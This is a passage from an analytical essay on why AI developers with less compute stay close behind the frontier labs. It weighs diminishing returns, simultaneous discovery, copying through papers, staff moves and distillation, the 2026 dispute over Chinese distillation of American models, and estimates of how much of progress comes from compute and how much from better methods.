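If the score has an upper limit, this gap always shrinks to zero eventually, because both developers approach the same ceiling. If the score has no upper limit, the gap disappears only when P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero as compute grows. (This second result also requires the score to grow fairly smoothly.)

The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. Taking the logarithm once turns the two growth paths into straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps growing. Taking it again makes the gap constant, at log(log b ÷ log a). For the follower to catch up, a score must therefore grow even more slowly than log log C, which rises by only 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when compute increases from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. Few useful measures without a ceiling are likely to meet this condition.

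Fogelson and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete. The leader and follower start level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The leader's task length doubles every seven months, and the follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

| | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
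| Leader's success rate on one-hour tasks | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Follower's success rate on one-hour tasks | 69.3% | 97.4% |
| Gap in success rate | 26.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Task length at which the leader succeeds half the time | 37.5 hours | 14,300 hours |
| Task length at which the follower succeeds half the time | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Gap in task length | 34.9 hours | 14,200 hours |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The two models would become almost interchangeable for a customer who only needs help with one-hour tasks, but the difference between them would grow for one who wants to hand over whole projects. Even on one-hour tasks, how interchangeable they are depends on how much failures matter. In 2033 the follower fails on about one task in 38 and the leader on about one in 3,800. The gap in their success rates has shrunk to a tenth of its earlier size, but the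 ratio between their failure rates has risen from 7 to about 100.

The follower's lag also grows in this example, from about 2.3 years in 2028 to 4.5 years in 2033. Real open-weight developers have stayed several months behind, so they can't resemble a follower whose budget never grows. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the same conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues note that capability on this kind of index rises in proportion to log C, which has no ceiling and grows faster than log log C. A follower whose effective compute grew more slowly than the leader's would therefore keep falling further behind on the index. The gap has stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the followers' effective compute has grown about as fast as the leaders'.

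Diminishing returns also can't explain why the lag is so short, because they slow the leader and the follower alike. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, and effective compute grows 14-fold a year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level after log 10 ÷ log 14 years, or about ten months, whatever the value of γ. The measured lag is only four to six months, so either effective compute has grown faster than this, or followers have made up for part of their compute shortage with better methods, copying or training aimed at public benchmarks.

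### Simultaneous discovery

Followers could also keep up by discovering the leaders' improvements independently, and the history of science has many examples of independent discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for instance, and Adams and Leverrier both predicted the existence of Neptune. *Social Change*, a review of Ogburn's theory, attributes such cases to existing culture, which supplies "the necessary stock of materials and concepts" and so makes inventions possible and even inevitable.

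The sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn their attention to the problem (Merton, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, 1963). He had earlier proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that more than one person makes them independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them. AI developers seem to meet both conditions, since they have similar tools and work on similar problems.

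These cases only partly support the shared-limits account, because they also fit a rival explanation. Newton and Leibniz had learned much of the same mathematics, and people who start from the same ideas may reach the same answer even if the problem has many other good solutions.

The large language models that preceded Chinchilla were alike because their developers shared a mistaken belief about how to divide compute between model size and training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher had 175 billion, 178 billion and 280 billion parameters, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this pattern to GPT-3's example and to influential advice from 2020, rather than to limits on hardware or data. The advice was that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as many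 tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, but it was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. It clearly outperformed all three earlier models.

Merton also warned that records of multiple discoveries usually leave out the people who worked on the same problem and failed. Discoveries coincide more often when more people are searching. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of finding a certain method within a year. The chance that at least two teams find it is 4% with two teams and 62% with ten. Frequent coincidences in AI may therefore occur because many capable teams are working on the same problems, rather than because those problems have few solutions.

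A better test is to try designs that nobody chose, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. If an unpopular design works as well as the common one at the same cost, the similarity is more likely due to shared habits. The case for shared limits becomes stronger if competent teams keep finding that the alternatives are worse.

### Similar representations don't mean similar costs

Some researchers have looked for convergence inside the models. A neural network represents each word, sentence or picture as a long list of numbers. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that these representations become more alike as models improve, even when one model learns from text and another from pictures. They tested whether items that one model represents as similar are also represented as similar in another, and found that the match tended to be closer between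 more capable models.

Critics question how much of this agreement is real, because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity, and some measures give larger networks higher scores simply because of their size. If the hypothesis is right, it supports one part of the shared-limits account, the idea that common data and objectives give different models the same target.

But it would reveal very little about the cost of reaching that target. Two models could represent every sentence identically even if one had needed ten times as much training compute and used five times as many parameters for each token. Similar representations don't guarantee similar ability either. Two models might both represent a geometry problem as close to other geometry problems, while only one can solve it. Solving it takes a long series of correct steps, and reinforcement learning can make a model better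 at completing them without much changing which problems it treats as similar.

### How to tell shared limits from scarcity

Both accounts predict that developers will try to save memory and computation, so finding such savings at one company can't distinguish between them. Comparing companies with different budgets and chips is more useful.

Two hypothetical companies, an American one with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a French startup with 2,000, show how the shared-limits and scarcity accounts differ. The shared-limits account predicts that both will choose similar designs for models of similar size, while the scarcity account predicts that the French company will go further to save computation. A Chinese startup with 2,000 H20s would be less informative, because the H20 is so slow at arithmetic that both accounts predict its users will favour methods that need less of it.

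New hardware could provide another test of the two accounts. In Epoch AI's simplest calculation for Kimi K2.6, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck at about 870 users per batch. If the next generation of chips doubled arithmetic speed but left memory speed unchanged, that number would rise to about 1,740. Every developer that bought the new chips would have more reason to use designs that read less from memory. Under the shared-limits account, rich and poor buyers should move toward these designs at about the same time, while developers that kept their old chips should have less reason to change. Under the scarcity account, the developers with the fewest chips should move first.

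The order of events can also help distinguish copying from independent work. If developers copy one another, a design should spread after someone publishes it or releases a model that uses it. If they are responding independently to new chips, several teams should start testing similar designs soon after the chips arrive, before any of them could have seen the others' work.

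## Copying: publication, staff movement and training on rivals' outputs

A follower can copy a leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, pursuing a result that the leader has shown to be possible, or training on the outputs of the leader's model. Whether this narrows the gap depends on how much the leader gains from the same channel. Epoch AI made this the key condition in an April 2026 essay on whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Written as a formula, the condition is:

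effective compute gap = compute gap × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

If a technique halves the compute that both companies need, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold, but the gap falls to fivefold if only the trailing company can use the technique.

Followers could also invent better methods themselves, but Epoch doubts that they will do so faster than the leaders. Google and OpenAI had plenty of compute when they developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scales, which helps the richest developers most. If Epoch is right, developers with little compute must rely heavily on copying.

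### Papers and open weights

A paper passes on a method, and sometimes the results of experiments that readers then don't have to repeat. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepSeek, is a good example. During reinforcement learning, the training program has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than the model's usual standard. The older PPO algorithm estimates that standard with a second model, usually about as large as the first. GRPO generates several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's:

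advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 16 answers per question. If four are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. The algorithm saves memory and computation because it doesn't need a second model. But DeepSeek published it, so a company with 100,000 chips can use it as easily as one with 2,000.

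Developers who learn a new method from a paper still have to train a model with it. Epoch suggests that a training run could plausibly take three months, and the leading developers keep improving in the meantime.

When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the finished model the same day. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from followers, so others learn little from the leading companies this way. Open weights mainly help followers learn from each other, and they help American companies too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on outputs from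 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers who change jobs can immediately pass on what companies don't publish, such as which experiments failed. Epoch notes that people have moved from OpenAI to the smaller Mistral, but also in the other direction. Many researchers leave universities, which have little compute, for companies that have a lot.

The leading developers pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch finds that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for local prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so relatively few take what they have learned back to Chinese developers.

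DeepSeek has kept most of the people behind its R1 model. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues mark authors who have left the company, and none of the 18 core contributors is marked in a revision that includes results from April 2025. Rivals could still read about DeepSeek's methods, so they had less need to hire its staff.

As with memory chips, it is hard to measure how much knowledge moves this way. Epoch cites general research on spillovers, which found that a 10% rise in R&D by firms with similar technology raises a company's market value by 2–3%. If that relationship held for a tenfold rise, the company's value would increase by about 60–100%. Market value is a poor proxy for efficiency, and the extrapolation is very long, but the result gives no reason to think that spillovers could make up for a tenfold compute gap.

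### How reasoning models spread after o1

Sometimes the most useful thing a developer learns from a rival is that a result is possible. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and five more runners did it in the next two years. A post on the blog sriramk uses this story to explain why the leading models have similar abilities.

Suppose a developer has four promising research directions, only one of which will work, and each costs $10 million to test. Testing them in random order until one works costs $25 million on average. If a rival announces which one worked, the developer can go straight to it and save an average of $15 million. The rival has already paid for its own search, so the announcement helps only the companies behind the rival, some of which are also rich.

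The usual example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 and, according to Brundage, published graphs showing that performance improved with more compute in both training and use. OpenAI didn't show users the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (30.1% against 47.0%). Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for o1, 4 × 10²⁵, is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o.

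DeepSeek could follow quickly partly because its engineers applied reinforcement learning to V3, a model they already had, instead of pretraining a new one. In one version, R1-Zero, they gave the model no worked examples and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, before OpenAI announced o1. It therefore had most of what it needed, and o1 probably helped mainly by showing that this kind of training was worth a lot of compute.

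R1-Zero still wasn't completely independent of OpenAI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

Other developers copied o1 more directly, or perhaps faster. By November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had used about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Epoch has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, a company with plenty of compute caught up well before DeepSeek.

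The sriramk post gives three reasons why rivals followed so quickly: strong competition, a shared pool of ideas, and roughly similar access to money and computing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have similar access, but DeepSeek doesn't. Because ideas were shared, several companies may already have been working on reasoning models when o1 appeared, which makes the effect of its announcement hard to isolate.

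### What distillation can transfer

To distil a model, a developer sends it questions, keeps the useful responses and trains its own model to predict them. The model that answers is the teacher and the one that learns is the student. The student can gain a skill even if its developer has no idea how the teacher acquired it. (In the original technical sense, the student learns all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, but customers of a closed model usually see only the text.)

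Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens by Epoch's estimate.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
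| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, which worked much worse than distilling a stronger model into it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that this version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

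How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. In Epoch's comparison, the students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH score. The smallest student solved 84% of the MATH problems but got only 34% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Comparing model sizes can also exaggerate the saving. The largest student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters, but R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the student needs just 14% less computation per token.

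*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested distillation on a wider range of tasks. The teacher model had 235 billion parameters and the largest student had 14 billion. After training on the teacher's reasoning, this student came within five points of the teacher on multiple-choice questions. It trailed by 10 points on general open-ended tasks and by 17 on open-ended mathematics. Small students also lost general skills if they trained only on mathematical reasoning. After this training, the smallest scored 8% on general open-ended tasks, compared with 32% for a version trained on mathematical answers without the reasoning.

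Training a student on the teacher's reasoning took more compute than training it on plain answers, because the reasoning was 5 to 20 times as long. For the same training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning. Students trained on reasoning also produced much longer outputs, so a developer that copies a reasoning model's ability may have a high cost per task.

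For broad ability, Epoch's best guess is that distillation saves several-fold in compute. Part of the evidence is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of similar size after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on what it contributed. (Epoch also describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, but the paper claims only that it narrowed the gap.)

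Similarly, GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch concludes that distillation could help a follower considerably but probably couldn't make up for a tenfold compute gap by itself.

A several-fold saving would still be enough to explain much of the short lag. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 14-fold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's was ten months behind. If distillation tripled the follower's effective compute and did nothing for the leader, the lag would fall to about five and a half months, within the measured range of four to six. Better methods or training aimed at public benchmarks could have the same effect. Leading companies also gain something from distillation,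 since they routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones and can use unreleased models as teachers.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, a follower can start collecting data from a new model almost immediately, but training on it takes longer.

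In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. Lambert considers the effect on DeepSeek negligible. But under the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to the benefit, which also depends on the quality of the tokens and on what the student model can already do.

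The American government took up the accusation in an April White House memo, which Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) describes. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from American models.

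The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it could have contributed only to later updates of those models. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judges from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher.

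The next day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The two replies are compatible, since a company can use distillation and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

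Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November 2026 report, carried by AsiaOne, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

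Technical arguments support the second view, at least for recent models. Lambert explains that developers use distillation mostly to give a model its first examples of a skill, before a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns mainly from its own attempts, so distillation should account for less of the final performance as developers put more compute into that stage. Distillation is still very useful for entering a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) makes a similar argument and cites R1-Zero as proof that a developer can manage without a teacher's reasoning. Lambert and Beren have both worked for developers that use distillation, so they have a stake in the question, as do Anthropic and the American government.

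Distillation may also matter more to some Chinese developers than to others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack good data and few firms in China sell it. Developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The September advisory complicates this explanation because it also names Alibaba, which is a large technology company, but Alibaba may depend on distillation less.

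### Borrowed experience and apparent inventiveness

The learning account can explain how followers stay close to leaders only if spillovers are large, and copying provides such spillovers. But what a company learns depends on how it copies. A company that reads about GRPO or hires someone who has used it can apply the method to new problems. A company that trains on Claude's answers gets the results of Anthropic's experience without learning how to design the tasks and graders behind them, so it may need to copy again when the leaders move into a new field. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned of this dependence.

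An effective ban on distillation would show how much followers have learned for themselves. Followers that have mastered the methods should keep pace, while those that relied on rivals' outputs should fall behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already working together against unauthorised distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The analysis treats the American campaign as a new round of technology controls. If the campaign succeeds, Interconnected expects a temporary setback, mostly for the independent companies.

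Copying can also make a company that is short of chips look more inventive than it is. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that observers mistake progress from distillation for evidence that Chinese developers have innovated their way around the controls. The low cost of distillation makes this plausible. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $2 million, a small fraction of the $141 million it spent on R&D compute in a year. Neither figure includes what Anthropic spent to develop the model that MiniMax queried.

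A chip shortage gives companies a reason to copy as well as to invent. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for developers who have money but can't get enough chips. To outsiders, distillation looks much like an efficient new training method, because in both cases a company with few chips releases a strong model.

Distillation can't explain everything DeepSeek achieved, though. A rival model's answers would not have shown DeepSeek's engineers how to keep H800 chips busy while data moved over slow connections, and the company developed GRPO itself. A researcher could measure how much of a follower's efficiency came from distillation by training the same model twice with the same methods, once with examples from rival models and once without. If the version trained without them needed three times as much compute to match the other, the examples would account for a threefold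 saving. Only the rest of the follower's efficiency could count as evidence that scarcity had made it inventive.

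## How much compute, common techniques and company skill each explain

Researchers describe the saving from distillation, or from any other change that makes training more efficient, as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

This measure uses the same unit for better methods and extra chips, so researchers can estimate how much progress came from spending more on compute, how much from techniques every developer could use, and how much from the skill of particular companies.

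The best-known estimate dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, efficiency improves about 2.7-fold a year. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both rates are right, better methods accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

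In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since described a serious weakness in the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

### One equation for 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed developers to differ. They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

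log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The scores are adjusted for lucky guesses. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared, and the developer effect measures how much better one company's models do than other companies' models with the same compute from the same period. The model effect is whatever remains.

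The period effect was 0.69 log-odds higher for models from July 2024 to March 2025 than for those from October 2022 to September 2023. Tenfold compute adds 0.79 log-odds, so the shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5. If a model from the early period scored 50%, a typical model from the late period with the same compute and developer would score 67%. The same progress would raise a score of 90% only to 95%.

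A 7.5-fold gain between the midpoints of those two periods works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, not far from Ho's 2024 estimate. But the progress wasn't steady. Models from October 2023 to June 2024 already showed the whole gain, and the estimate for the following nine months was no higher.

### Why compute matters most at the top

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds, developers explain 14% and periods about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Compute matters much more for the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the early period, at 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the late period, at 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues divide the improvement as follows:

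| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between developers | +0.3 |
| Difference between individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (components are rounded) | +2.5 |

By their estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. That difference alone predicts a larger improvement than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would suggest.

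Their main finding, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a slightly different calculation. They estimate that compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on where one starts counting compute, just as percentages of an Arena rating depend on where the scale starts. The published coefficients give both shares if counting starts at about 10¹⁸ operations, but starting at 10²¹ would lower them to about 62% and 84%. The breakdown of the change between the two models doesn't depend on the starting point, so it is better evidence.

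This result depends on an outsider's estimate that GPT-4.5's training took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That estimate looks high because it is eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. But if GPT-4.5 used only 5 × 10²⁶ operations, compute would still account for 2.2 of the 2.5 points.

The result is much less secure for DeepSeek. As a check, Mertens and colleagues removed the proprietary models whose compute figures came from that outside source. DeepSeek V3 was then the best late model, with a score of 73.2%, and compute appeared to account for 1.5 points of its improvement over Llama 2. (Their table gives a total improvement of 2.5 points, but the two models' scores imply 1.8.) They put V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what their formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters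 for each token, so the formula should give about 3.3 × 10²⁴, close to the 3.7 × 10²⁴ implied by DeepSeek's own count of operations per token. With either figure and the same coefficient, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points.

The two cases suggest that leaders and followers get their results in different ways. OpenAI reached the top score mainly by using far more compute. DeepSeek came fairly close mainly by other means, which could include better methods, better data or copying.

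### Which developers get more from their compute?

Mertens and colleagues also estimate how efficiently each company uses compute compared with small developers. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals, calculated from their published coefficients and standard errors.

| Developer | Compute-equivalent gain over small developers | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
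| 01.AI | 23 | 9–57 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates in this table mostly don't fit the idea that a shortage of compute makes companies use it more efficiently, which would put DeepSeek near the top and Microsoft and Nvidia near the bottom. Nvidia designs the chips that other companies are short of, yet its models appear to use compute most efficiently. DeepSeek has the lowest estimate in the table, though it isn't clearly different from the small developers. 01.AI, a Chinese startup, does well, but one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

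The table doesn't refute the scarcity account either, because several problems distort its ranking. For example, counting all of V3's parameters overstates its compute about 18-fold. If the same error affected all of DeepSeek's models equally, correcting it would raise the company's estimate from 2.3 to about 41. The actual correction depends on how many of its models in the dataset are mixtures of experts.

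Microsoft's advantage may be largely confined to small models. Its Phi series relies heavily on synthetic data, which larger models can generate. Mertens and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of large developers' models, split at the median training compute. In the half trained with more compute, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek falls from 26-fold to 1.3-fold, and DeepSeek appears about six times as efficient as Alibaba and seven times as efficient as Meta.

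The comparison with small developers is also hard to interpret. Most models in the dataset are adaptations of others, and 770 of them derive from 211 base models. An adapted model is assigned the training tokens of its base model, even if another company trained that base model. A small developer's estimate may therefore partly reflect how it adapted a model from Meta or Alibaba, rather than how well it can train one from scratch.

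Models from the same developer differ more in efficiency than most companies do. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, which might mean scoring 65% rather than 35%. Some of this variation comes from experiments that worked or failed, and some from models that specialise in other tasks. Some also comes from errors in the compute estimates. Changes in a company's skill over time add to the variation too, because the equation gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. The 41-fold figure therefore overstates how much companies' methods vary from one model to the next, but it is still a reason not to judge a company by one efficient model.

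### What the dataset misses

The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models because nobody had published enough about the compute they use while answering. With ten of them included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. The result may therefore describe the models of 2023 and 2024 better than those of late 2026, which depend much more on reinforcement learning.

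MMLU-Pro also tests some skills more than others. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. The shared gain was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and the spread between individual models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Compute still accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' performance. Some developers had probably focused especially on mathematics, so a company's measured efficiency depends partly on whether the test matches its priorities.

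Distilling a model from a strong teacher also makes a developer appear very efficient, because training compute normally includes only the student's own training. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer that already has the teacher does save this compute, but a company starting with nothing would have to train the teacher first.

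This affects one of the paper's most striking results, a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 used about 10²³·¹ operations to reach that score, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10²¹·⁴. Mertens and colleagues attribute roughly half of the saving to shared progress and half to the developer's own techniques. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained with the larger model as its teacher. The recorded compute is enough for only about 100 billion training tokens, so it can't include the larger model's training. At least part of the saving attributed to Nvidia's own techniques therefore comes from compute that Nvidia had already used to train the larger model.

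### Rebuilding a decade of progress from its parts

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find out which inventions had made training more efficient (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They tried to explain the 22,000-fold rise in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one feature at a time. They trained small transformers of 3.6 million parameters and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes helped only a little:

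- A newer activation function, the simple operation that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships, gave a gain of 1.17.
- A newer way of telling the model where each token stands in the text gave 1.44.
- Moving and simplifying the steps that keep numbers inside the network at a stable size gave up to 1.87.
- AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting parameters, gave 1.67 over an older one.

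Changing how the size of the adjustments falls during training made less than 5% difference.

These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the switch to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before the transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in its original car because the other parts don't fit it. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times too small.

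They then tested whether some inventions help more at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted curves to the best results:

transformer's reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM's reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. When a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24, to match it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. A transformer without four of the newer features had almost the same exponent as the modern version, so the benefit of those features didn't grow with compute in this way.

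A second change also became more valuable with scale, the correction of the mistaken advice about model size and training data that GPT-3 and its rivals had followed. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula. By that calculation, the correction was worth only 1.2 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. (They used the original exponents, not the ones that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.)

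At a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical for notable models in 2023, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

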